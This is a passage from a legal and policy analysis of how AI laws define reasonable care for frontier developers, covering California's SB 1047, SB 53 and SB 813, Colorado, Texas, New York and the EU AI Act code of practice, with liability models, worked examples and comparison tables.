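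A firm that follows a non-binding example can still be held liable, so in this model the examples only change the firm's estimate of the chances. Suppose examples convince firms and courts that 20 is about right, so that the four chances become 1, 0.95, 0.1 and 0. The firm's costs are then 60, 43.25, 22 and 30, and it spends 20, almost as if the standard were clear. But if all the examples are cheap measures, people may conclude that 10 is usually enough. With chances of 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the costs are 60, 13.5, 21 and 30, and the firm spends 10. This is a real concern because people in the accounting experiments followed an example even when their own case was different.

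The model depends on how courts calculate damages. The table assumes that a liable firm pays for all the harm. If it paid only for the extra harm caused by falling short of the standard, a small lapse would cost it very little, and uncertainty could lead firms to take too little care but not too much. Calfee and Craswell note that courts sometimes award full damages where care only changes the probability of an accident, because nobody can show which accidents would have happened anyway. A theft of model weights would probably be such a case.

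They also assume that firms are indifferent to risk and can pay what they owe. An AI developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, which would push it towards taking less care than the model predicts.

Later theorists have paid more attention to how uncertainty harms firms. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that when the law becomes vaguer, a firm gains little by adjusting its level of care but loses more from the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove. They think this helps to explain why large companies with good lawyers lobby for clarity, and will even accept less favourable rules to get it. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which approaches the question from legal practice, concludes that lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions, a less ambiguous result than Calfee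 and Craswell's.

### Consistency over time

None of these studies followed one set of examples for years to see whether verdicts drifted. However, *Probabilistic Compliance* predicts that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still uncertain. Adding examples would be one way to clarify it, though advisers would then have new text to study.

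Verdicts should sometimes change as circumstances do. Going to sea without a radio might have been reasonable before good sets became cheap, but a court that still said so afterwards would have been wrong, even though its verdicts were consistent. An example written before the change could lead readers to keep giving the old answer, especially if they follow it as closely as the accountants did. Dating each example and giving the reason for its result would at least let readers see when that reason no longer holds.

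American nursing-home standards also multiplied without anyone planning it. According to the Braithwaites, homes that received bad ratings complained that broad standards were subjective. Consumer groups thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators, scientists and lawyers wanted more precision for their own reasons. The government responded each time by splitting a broad standard into narrower ones, and later split some of those again. Reforms in 1986 cut the number of federal standards from more than 500 to 357, but a law passed the following year led to many new ones.

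A list of non-binding examples could grow as the customs checklist did, because it is also easy to expand. Adding examples helps keep the list up to date, but somebody also has to remove old ones, or the list will eventually be too long to use as a whole.

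## American AI laws from SB 1047 to SB 813

Since 2024, American state legislators have tried several ways of telling AI companies what careful conduct involves. California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a duty of reasonable care with a short list of factors for judges to consider. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", make sure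 it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

The protocol was meant to turn this standard into rules that the developer set for itself. These had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. But following the protocol was not enough. A separate clause required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures", and every year a senior officer had to tell the Attorney General how likely the protocol was to prove insufficient. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, which defends SB 1047, describes the bill as requiring reasonable care in creating and following a protocol. It omits the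 clause on other measures, which would have caused developers the most uncertainty.

### The four considerations

Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have looked at four things, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models
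- the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk of critical harm

Suppose a developer's protocol requires two people to approve every copy of the model weights. Engineers switch the control off for a month to meet a deadline, and during that month an employee steals the weights and sells them to a group that attacks a power grid. The protocol was good, but the developer did not follow it. If its three closest rivals never had a two-person rule, comparison with them helps the developer. The bill did not specify how much each of the four considerations should count, so one judge might stress the good protocol and another the month without the control.

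The comparison with rivals fits what Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper*, since common practice counted as evidence but did not settle the matter. It would have been unusual, though, because very few companies train models this expensive, and one rival that improved its protocol could make everyone else's "inferior". Developers could redact the copies they published, while the Attorney General could demand the full text, so a developer could not see everything a court might compare its own protocol with.

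None of the four considerations named a measure. A company could not have learned from them whether it needed special hardware, only that its protocol should be good and compare well with others. For more detail, SB 1047 required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST. Developers could not ignore the guidance but did not have to follow it, which is roughly how Barzilay treated the lawyers' letter in *Optrex*.

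The bill contained one presumption, which covered developers' duty to tell employees about their rights as whistleblowers. A developer was "presumed to be in compliance" if it displayed a notice in its workplaces and gave equivalent notice to new and remote staff. It could also qualify by sending every employee a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledged it. Legislators could list sufficient steps for this duty because anyone can check whether a notice has been posted, but they had no such list for preventing a catastrophe.

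### The argument over vagueness

An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which critics read as close to a guarantee. A later version required "reasonable care" instead, which gave supporters a simple answer to complaints about vagueness. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called reasonable care "the default standard in common law" and pointed out that developers would not have to prevent every harm. On this view, the bill added little uncertainty because a developer who carelessly hurts people can already be sued for negligence.

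Supporters were right that the phrase is familiar, but no court had decided what it requires of a company training a frontier model. The bill also let the Attorney General seek a penalty, on top of any damages, if a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In ordinary negligence law, a defendant normally owes nothing for a threat that causes no harm. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is up to $10 million for a first violation.

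A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to Zvi's guide, worried that a court could stretch one phrase in the definition of harm, "other grave harms to public safety and security", to suit the politics of the day. The full clause is narrower than that quotation, covering only harms "of comparable severity" to the listed ones. A court would still have had to decide which harms are comparable to mass casualties, but it could not have treated an ordinary software fault as a critical harm.

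In his veto message, however, Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the risks it poses. The veto therefore left open whether a "reasonable care" standard with a list of considerations would work.

### Presumptions and defences in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in May 2024, deals with discrimination rather than catastrophe. The 2024 text requires companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It also includes two of the devices that SB 1047 lacked.

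Colorado's Act protects companies in two ways. The first is a rebuttable presumption that a company used reasonable care if it carried out the Act's specific duties, such as documenting its system and assessing its effects. The second is an affirmative defence for a company that finds and corrects a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) or internal review, and otherwise follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. Colorado therefore requires the company to have found its own violation as well as followed a framework, whereas in Ohio conforming to a framework is enough to defeat a negligence claim over a data breach.

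Suppose a bank discovers in a routine test that its lending software unfairly rejects older applicants, and fixes the software. If the bank also follows the NIST framework, it has a defence. If the Attorney General discovers the problem first, following NIST gives the bank no defence, though the bank may still benefit from the presumption. Companies therefore have a reason to keep testing after they adopt a framework.

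Colorado's legislature could not agree on how to rewrite the Act, so in August 2025 it postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording is therefore more useful as an example of how a presumption and a defence can fit together than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, relies much less on whether a company took care. It mainly bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, and the bans generally depend on the company's intent. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation itself through feedback, through adversarial testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on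 generative AI or another recognised framework.

The NIST framework therefore matters less in Texas than in Colorado. A Texas company that finds the problem by adversarial testing can use the defence without following a framework. If it relies on internal review instead, "substantially complies" is open to the same argument as Ohio's "reasonably conforms". But where a ban covers only intentional conduct, a company that was merely careless has usually not broken it, so fewer cases should depend on the defence.

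### From a duty of care to a published promise

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which dropped the general duty to take reasonable care. The Act requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier safety framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

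SB 53 lists topics that the framework must cover, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, secures unreleased model weights and incorporates national and international standards. The list does not specify what the developer must promise on each topic. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to protecting weights, but the Act does not set a minimum level of protection.

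The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if a large developer:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Late amendments weakened these provisions. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly independent audits of whether developers were following their own protocols.

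The month without the two-person rule would be a simpler case under SB 53. If the published framework promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights, the developer broke that promise, and the Attorney General would not have to show that a careful company would have kept the rule or that anybody was harmed. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework promised only "appropriate" controls could much more easily dispute that it had broken its promise, so developers worried about the penalty have a reason to draft their frameworks loosely. A developer may also change a promise it finds burdensome, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

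SB 53 does not make following a framework a defence to negligence, so somebody injured by a model can still argue that the framework was too weak to count as reasonable care.

For incident reporting, SB 53 includes something close to a safe harbour. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares that it will follow the designated document, and does so, counts as complying with California's reporting duty. Reporting suits this treatment because an official can check whether a report reached the right recipient by the deadline.

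New York made a similar change to its bill before the governor signed it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with wording based on SB 53. The amended Act drops the deployment ban and requires published frameworks instead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court will mostly have to compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, whereas the original text might have required it to decide whether releasing a particular model was reasonable.

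### The liability shield in the first SB 813

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives developers legal protection for good safety practices. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, began as an attempt to provide it. State Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Certification was voluntary, but McNerney's office advertised "certain legal protections" for developers who obtained it.

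The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April, explains that certification under the bill was an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", covered companies that used the certified AI as well as those that made it.

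The committee's staff illustrated the problem with a company that buys a certified AI application for its fleet of self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because the company did not intend the death. The staff added that such a company would have a reason not to look for dangers, because evidence that it knew about them might be used to show intent.

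Critics made three further objections. A developer would have little financial reason to improve its safety once it had a certificate, which the staff called a "check-the-box" approach. The MROs might lower their standards to compete for customers. And a coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that the shield would still apply if the Attorney General had started to remove the MRO's designation, because it depended only on whether the AI was certified when the injury occurred. The coalition gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger aircraft.

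Supporters replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent specialists could write strong standards and keep them current while still answering to the government. They also argued that the bill would give companies an incentive to meet those standards. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the scheme's predictability but warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith.

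Specialists might write better standards than legislators for these reasons, but that doesn't explain why a certificate should defeat every negligence claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, noted that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good industry standards. Following an MRO's good standards would therefore help a company even without the shield, while a shield based on poor standards would leave injured people to bear the losses from the MRO's mistake. Supporters could fairly answer that few companies will pay for a voluntary audit without a certain benefit. The committee's staff guessed that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

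Business groups also opposed the draft, for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that phrases such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" had no objective criteria. With such unclear conditions for the safe harbour, much of the work of interpreting vague standards would have moved from courts to certifiers.

### How the shield shrank

At the April hearing McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used due care. The presumption protected only developers, and a claimant could easily overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". A claimant in a negligence case already has to bring evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have changed little for anyone with a serious case.

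The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill by ten votes to none, but it stalled in the Appropriations Committee on 23 May 2025, according to the California Legislature's record. McNerney revived it in January 2026. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the new version, in which a state commission would oversee "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that this version no longer included the presumption.

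In July, McNerney accepted amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that restored a much weaker version of a clause about lawsuits. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and its power to write standards from the bill, and on 30 August the Senate accepted the final text by 37 to 0.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit | Who can rely on it |
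|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. | Developers, and others who deploy or use the certified AI |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome. | Developers |
| January 2026 | The bill gives it no special effect. | Nobody |
| September 2026, as signed | The fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive. | The text names no side |

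### What an audit now does in court

Section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies when somebody claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. It makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" if the auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter".

This is neither a safe harbour nor a presumption. In the self-driving fleet case, the company could tell the court about the audit, and the family could not have that evidence excluded as irrelevant. But the court could still find the company careless for ignoring the problems it noticed. An audit may well reduce a company's liability by persuading a judge or jury that the company was careful, but the Act does not guarantee this. The result is close to what the Consumer Attorneys described in 2025 as existing law.

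The clause refers to whether an audit took place, whatever its result. A claimant could therefore also use an audit, for instance by showing that the auditor found the fault that later caused the harm and that the developer did nothing. The letter from Optrex's lawyers had a similar effect. Because the Act makes audits voluntary, a developer that expects a critical report may prefer not to commission one.

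Developers that skip the audit face less legal risk than under a mandatory scheme, but they still face some. The Act does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard", and the word "solely" leaves a claimant free to cite the failure alongside other evidence. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the considerations could expressly count against a developer, because they included an inferior protocol.

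The phrase "a standard identified under this chapter" is the hardest to apply. Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a trade body whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, points out that the bill does not clearly make anyone responsible for identifying standards for this purpose. The Government Operations Agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes criteria for choosing IVOs, and working groups are to help with "the identification of standards". Neither provision sets out when a standard counts as identified, or how a court should decide whether it suits the AI system in the case.

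The July text was clearer. It required the audit to follow a standard "published" by the commission, which had to state the date of each standard and the type of AI it applied to. When legislators removed the commission in August, they changed "published" to "identified" and dropped the words that tied the audit to "the system or model". The trade body's letter welcomed the commission's removal but complained about undefined standards, a problem the removal had largely caused. The Act no longer rules out using an audit of an unrelated product, though a sensible judge would presumably ignore one.

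The trade body also feared that the clause would make voluntary audits a "de facto expectation", because companies would buy them to prepare for lawsuits. It asked legislators to specify that the absence of an audit "may not independently be used to establish negligence, fault, or liability", but the signed text does not include this. The fear is reasonable for large companies with much to lose in court, though customs importers are under more pressure to use their checklist because they have to prove that they took care.

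The Act takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements for IVOs. A company may therefore have no identified standard to use for much of 2027. The agency must choose IVOs with enough technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. Those companies may pay the IVOs at market rates, but no payment may depend on the result of the assessment.

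AB 1405, a companion law signed the same day, provides for the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026). MLex (2026) reports that the law sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and quotes an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". SB 813 does not require any company to be audited, so her prediction depends on later laws.

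### Compulsory audits and the federal proposals

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by 1 July Governor J.B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it.

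The leading federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, for comment before any bill is introduced. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the Act and had an adequate framework. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, write voluntary standards and refer problems to the Attorney General.

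Checking adequacy requires the judgment that SB 53 avoided. A developer with a loose framework could follow it perfectly and still be assessed poorly. Two IVOs might disagree about the same developer, as the nursing-home inspectors did, unless the center's standards gave them a shared meaning of "adequate". Those standards would be voluntary for developers, so in practice they could work much like a list of non-binding examples.

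Anthropic published its own legislative proposals the same month. They would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the level of risk. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail "high standards of safety".

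Anthropic did not offer a fixed list of measures that would meet those standards. In 2024 it had argued that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and that governments and companies would have to find out by trying. In 2026 it therefore proposed that the government develop and publish standards for evaluators and consider licensing them. These recommendations to legislators, like the Obernolte and Trahan draft, have no legal force.

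## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on frontier developers and gives them three ways to show compliance. *Article 55* sets out the main duties. It covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning companies that put the most capable models on the EU market. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently. A systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

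These providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

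"Adequate" leaves as much open as "reasonable", because Article 55 names no particular security measures.

*Article 53* of the AI Act also requires all providers of general-purpose models, including less capable models, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

### Three routes to compliance

A provider can rely on a code of practice, comply with a harmonised standard or show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which are almost identically worded, give these routes different legal effects. Complying with a harmonised standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers. Providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that uses neither has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are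 adequate.

A company that signs the code has a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still reject that argument. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.) Article 56 lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but even then Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. Ofcom, by contrast, must treat a provider as compliant once the provider has taken every applicable measure in Ofcom's codes.

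Signing the code still has practical advantages. The Commission expects providers that have not signed to explain how their measures meet the Act, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's, according to guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). These providers may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Under Article 101, the Commission also takes a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

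Companies that reject the code don't have to take its measures, but because of the gap analysis they may well have to explain, measure by measure, what they do instead.

The code protects providers least on copyright. Following its copyright chapter helps a provider show that it has the policy Article 53 requires, but according to the AI Office's text, doing so does not amount to compliance with copyright law. Signatories must check that their policies satisfy member states' national laws, so an author could still sue a company that had followed the whole chapter.

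### Who wrote the safety chapter, and for whom

Independent experts appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter over nine months. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but considered their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

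In their statement, the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply. They worried that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would soon capture hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise it or find another way to exclude the less advanced models. On Kaplow's account of rules, detailed requirements work best when the companies they cover are alike. An expensive security programme may suit a dozen of the richest AI developers but make little sense for developers with far less money.

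The chairs also wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. Without updates, a detailed code would become outdated. The chapter partly avoids this by referring to the "state of the art" instead of naming particular techniques. Its requirements can therefore become stricter without any change to the text, but companies have to work out for themselves when that has happened.

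### Examples and default measures

The chapter has ten commitments, and its drafters used very different techniques to give them content. The clearest contrast is between safety and security.

Measure 5.1 covers safety mitigations, the safeguards that stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Signatories must implement mitigations that are "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Jailbreaking, in which users write prompts to get round a model's refusals, is one form of such pressure. The measure lists eight examples of mitigations, including filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access to vetted users first. The eighth example covers any "other emerging safety mitigations".

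The examples in Measure 5.1 are non-binding, so a developer that doesn't filter its training data can still comply if its other safeguards are strong enough. Using an example doesn't guarantee compliance either. For instance, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough if users can easily get around the refusals. Developers must give the AI Office a "Model Report" that describes every safety mitigation they use, how these satisfy Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are, but they do not have to explain why they left out an example.

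The code treats security differently, setting out 25 objectives in Appendix 4 and pairing each with measures for achieving it. To prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or in transit, for example, a signatory should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip. To protect weights from people who take a job to steal them, it should run background checks on anyone who might get access. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may depart from any listed measure, for instance because its digital infrastructure is unusual, but must then achieve the same objective by other means and justify the substitute in its Model Report.

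A developer that keeps its encryption keys in another kind of secure hardware can probably show that this protects the weights just as well. If it relied on guards at its data centres instead of encryption, it would have to explain how they would stop someone who intercepts a copy sent between sites, and it probably couldn't.

This is comply or explain, with the extra condition that the alternative has to work. It also narrows the kind of expert dispute Judge Tjoflat imagined in *LabMD* to a single question, whether the company's substitute achieves a stated objective.

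Appendix 4 is not a safe harbour. Measure 6.2 requires signatories to implement appropriate mitigations to meet their "Security Goal", *including* those in Appendix 4. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that is "the minimum required" and indicates further items. A developer could therefore implement all 25 sets of measures and still fall short of its goal.

The security goal states which attackers the developer intends to keep out. It must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These groups already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A developer whose model would interest a foreign intelligence service has to plan for a stronger attacker, and Appendix 4 does not specify the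 security measures this requires. The chapter refers developers to outside guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights.

The choice of words matters to anyone who borrows this text, because the chapter's glossary distinguishes between phrases that mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. "Mitigations, including data filtering" makes data filtering compulsory, while "examples of mitigations are data filtering" leaves it optional.

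The chapter also uses three other techniques, which the table sets beside these two.

| Technique | Where the chapter uses it | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding examples | Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Implement appropriate mitigations, from the list or not |
| Examples to take into account | Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Consider eleven methods, such as user feedback and rewards for finding bugs, and then monitor appropriately |
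| Default measures with fixed objectives | Security (Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4) | Take the listed measure, or achieve its objective another way and justify this |
| Presumption | Internal responsibilities (Measure 8.1) | Adopt the structure described, or allocate responsibilities clearly in another way |
| Rules | Deadlines for reporting incidents (Measure 9.3) | Report within a fixed period, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or ten days for a death |

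Measure 8.1 comes closest to a safe harbour. A signatory is presumed to satisfy it if a board committee oversees systemic risk, senior research or product executives are responsible for managing that risk, another executive who does not run research or products monitors the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks it. The drafters could describe a sufficient arrangement here because an outsider can verify it from an organisation chart. SB 1047 likewise kept its only presumption for whistleblower notices. But Measure 8.1's presumption applies only "as appropriate" to the risks, and it covers one measure of the code, not the duties in Article 55.

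One example in the chapter already shows signs of becoming a norm. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time, and adds that "for example" at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Kodama and Chen tell company staff in their guide that the code *recommends* at least 20 business days. This is a fair summary for a busy reader, but it omits the word "most". A team studying an unusual risk might need 40 days, and a manager with a release date to meet could cite the 20-day figure. The accountants in Clor-Proell and Nelson's experiments followed examples in much the same way.

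### Acceptable risk and "similarly safe" models

The strictest sentence in the chapter, in Measure 4.2, commits signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not, signatories must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

The company decides what "acceptable" means. For each risk, Measure 4.1 normally requires it to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. The chapter sets no maximum level for any of the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical,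 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Suppose one developer requires extra safeguards once its model gives substantial help to a trained biologist, and another only once its model can guide a beginner. Both have measurable tiers, yet they may release models that carry very different risks. SB 53 permits the same variation because it relies on the developer's own framework. The European version is tougher because the developer has to justify its choice to the AI Office, which sees the framework and, in nearly all cases, the Model Report without redactions. An official who finds the second developer's reasoning weak has grounds to challenge it. But without a common threshold, consistency between companies depends mostly on the official's judgment.

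Following common practice does not guarantee that a company's measures are appropriate either. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as best, and the "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's copy, appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The definitions thus allow for Hand's point in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry may lag behind. Unlike a fixed list, this standard gives signatories a reason to keep improving, but it also means that a company can fall behind simply because a rival finds a better method.

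Under the code, a signatory whose model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process does not have to obtain independent external evaluation, give outside researchers free access after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still justify to the AI Office its claim that the model is similarly safe or safer.

The older "safe reference model" must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before July 2025. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and the signatory must know enough about how it works. The new model then has to pass three tests:

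- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- The signatory knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The provision makes sense for a developer that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested. The date exemption lets an old model serve as a reference even if it never had the full assessment. The benchmark test limits this apparent loophole, because a new frontier model will usually score well above anything released before July 2025, and its developer then cannot use the exemption for it.

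Signatories may be able to get round the test gradually, because they are allowed to disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 70 on a benchmark for cyberattacks. Its successor scores 71 and counts as similarly safe, and the next model scores 72 and uses the second as its reference. After ten such steps the model scores 80, and no outside evaluator has examined any model since the first. The best reply is that a model excused from part of the assessment has not "completed the full" process and so cannot itself be a reference. The chapter seems to support this, because elsewhere it treats external evaluation as a part of the process that similarly safe models are exempt from, but an explicit sentence would have been better.

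### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Both complaints have some merit. The safety chapter repeatedly uses the vague word "appropriate", and it mentions board committees and independent external evaluators, which Article 55 does not. But Meta is still bound by Article 55, which is worded more vaguely than the code, and in its guidelines the Commission still invites Meta to compare its measures with the code. Refusing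 to sign mainly gives Meta more freedom to argue that a particular measure is unnecessary.

### The missing standards

Frontier developers do not yet appear able to rely on the presumption of conformity. Standards have also been slow for the rest of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, partly attributes the greater-than-expected burden of compliance for high-risk AI systems to "the delayed preparation of standards". These systems are a separate category with their own duties. The regulation postponed the rules for them to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the system is built into a regulated product.

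A standard for frontier models would be harder to write, because it would have to specify what counts as adequate evaluation or acceptable risk, much of which the experts who drafted the code left to each company. Standards could also be issued separately for different duties. If one covered only cybersecurity, a developer that met it would be presumed to comply with that duty but not with the duty to assess risk.

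Some signatories might not welcome a harmonised standard, because both articles let providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this wording would then require a company that had organised its safety work around the code to adopt the standard or defend its existing methods as alternative means of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

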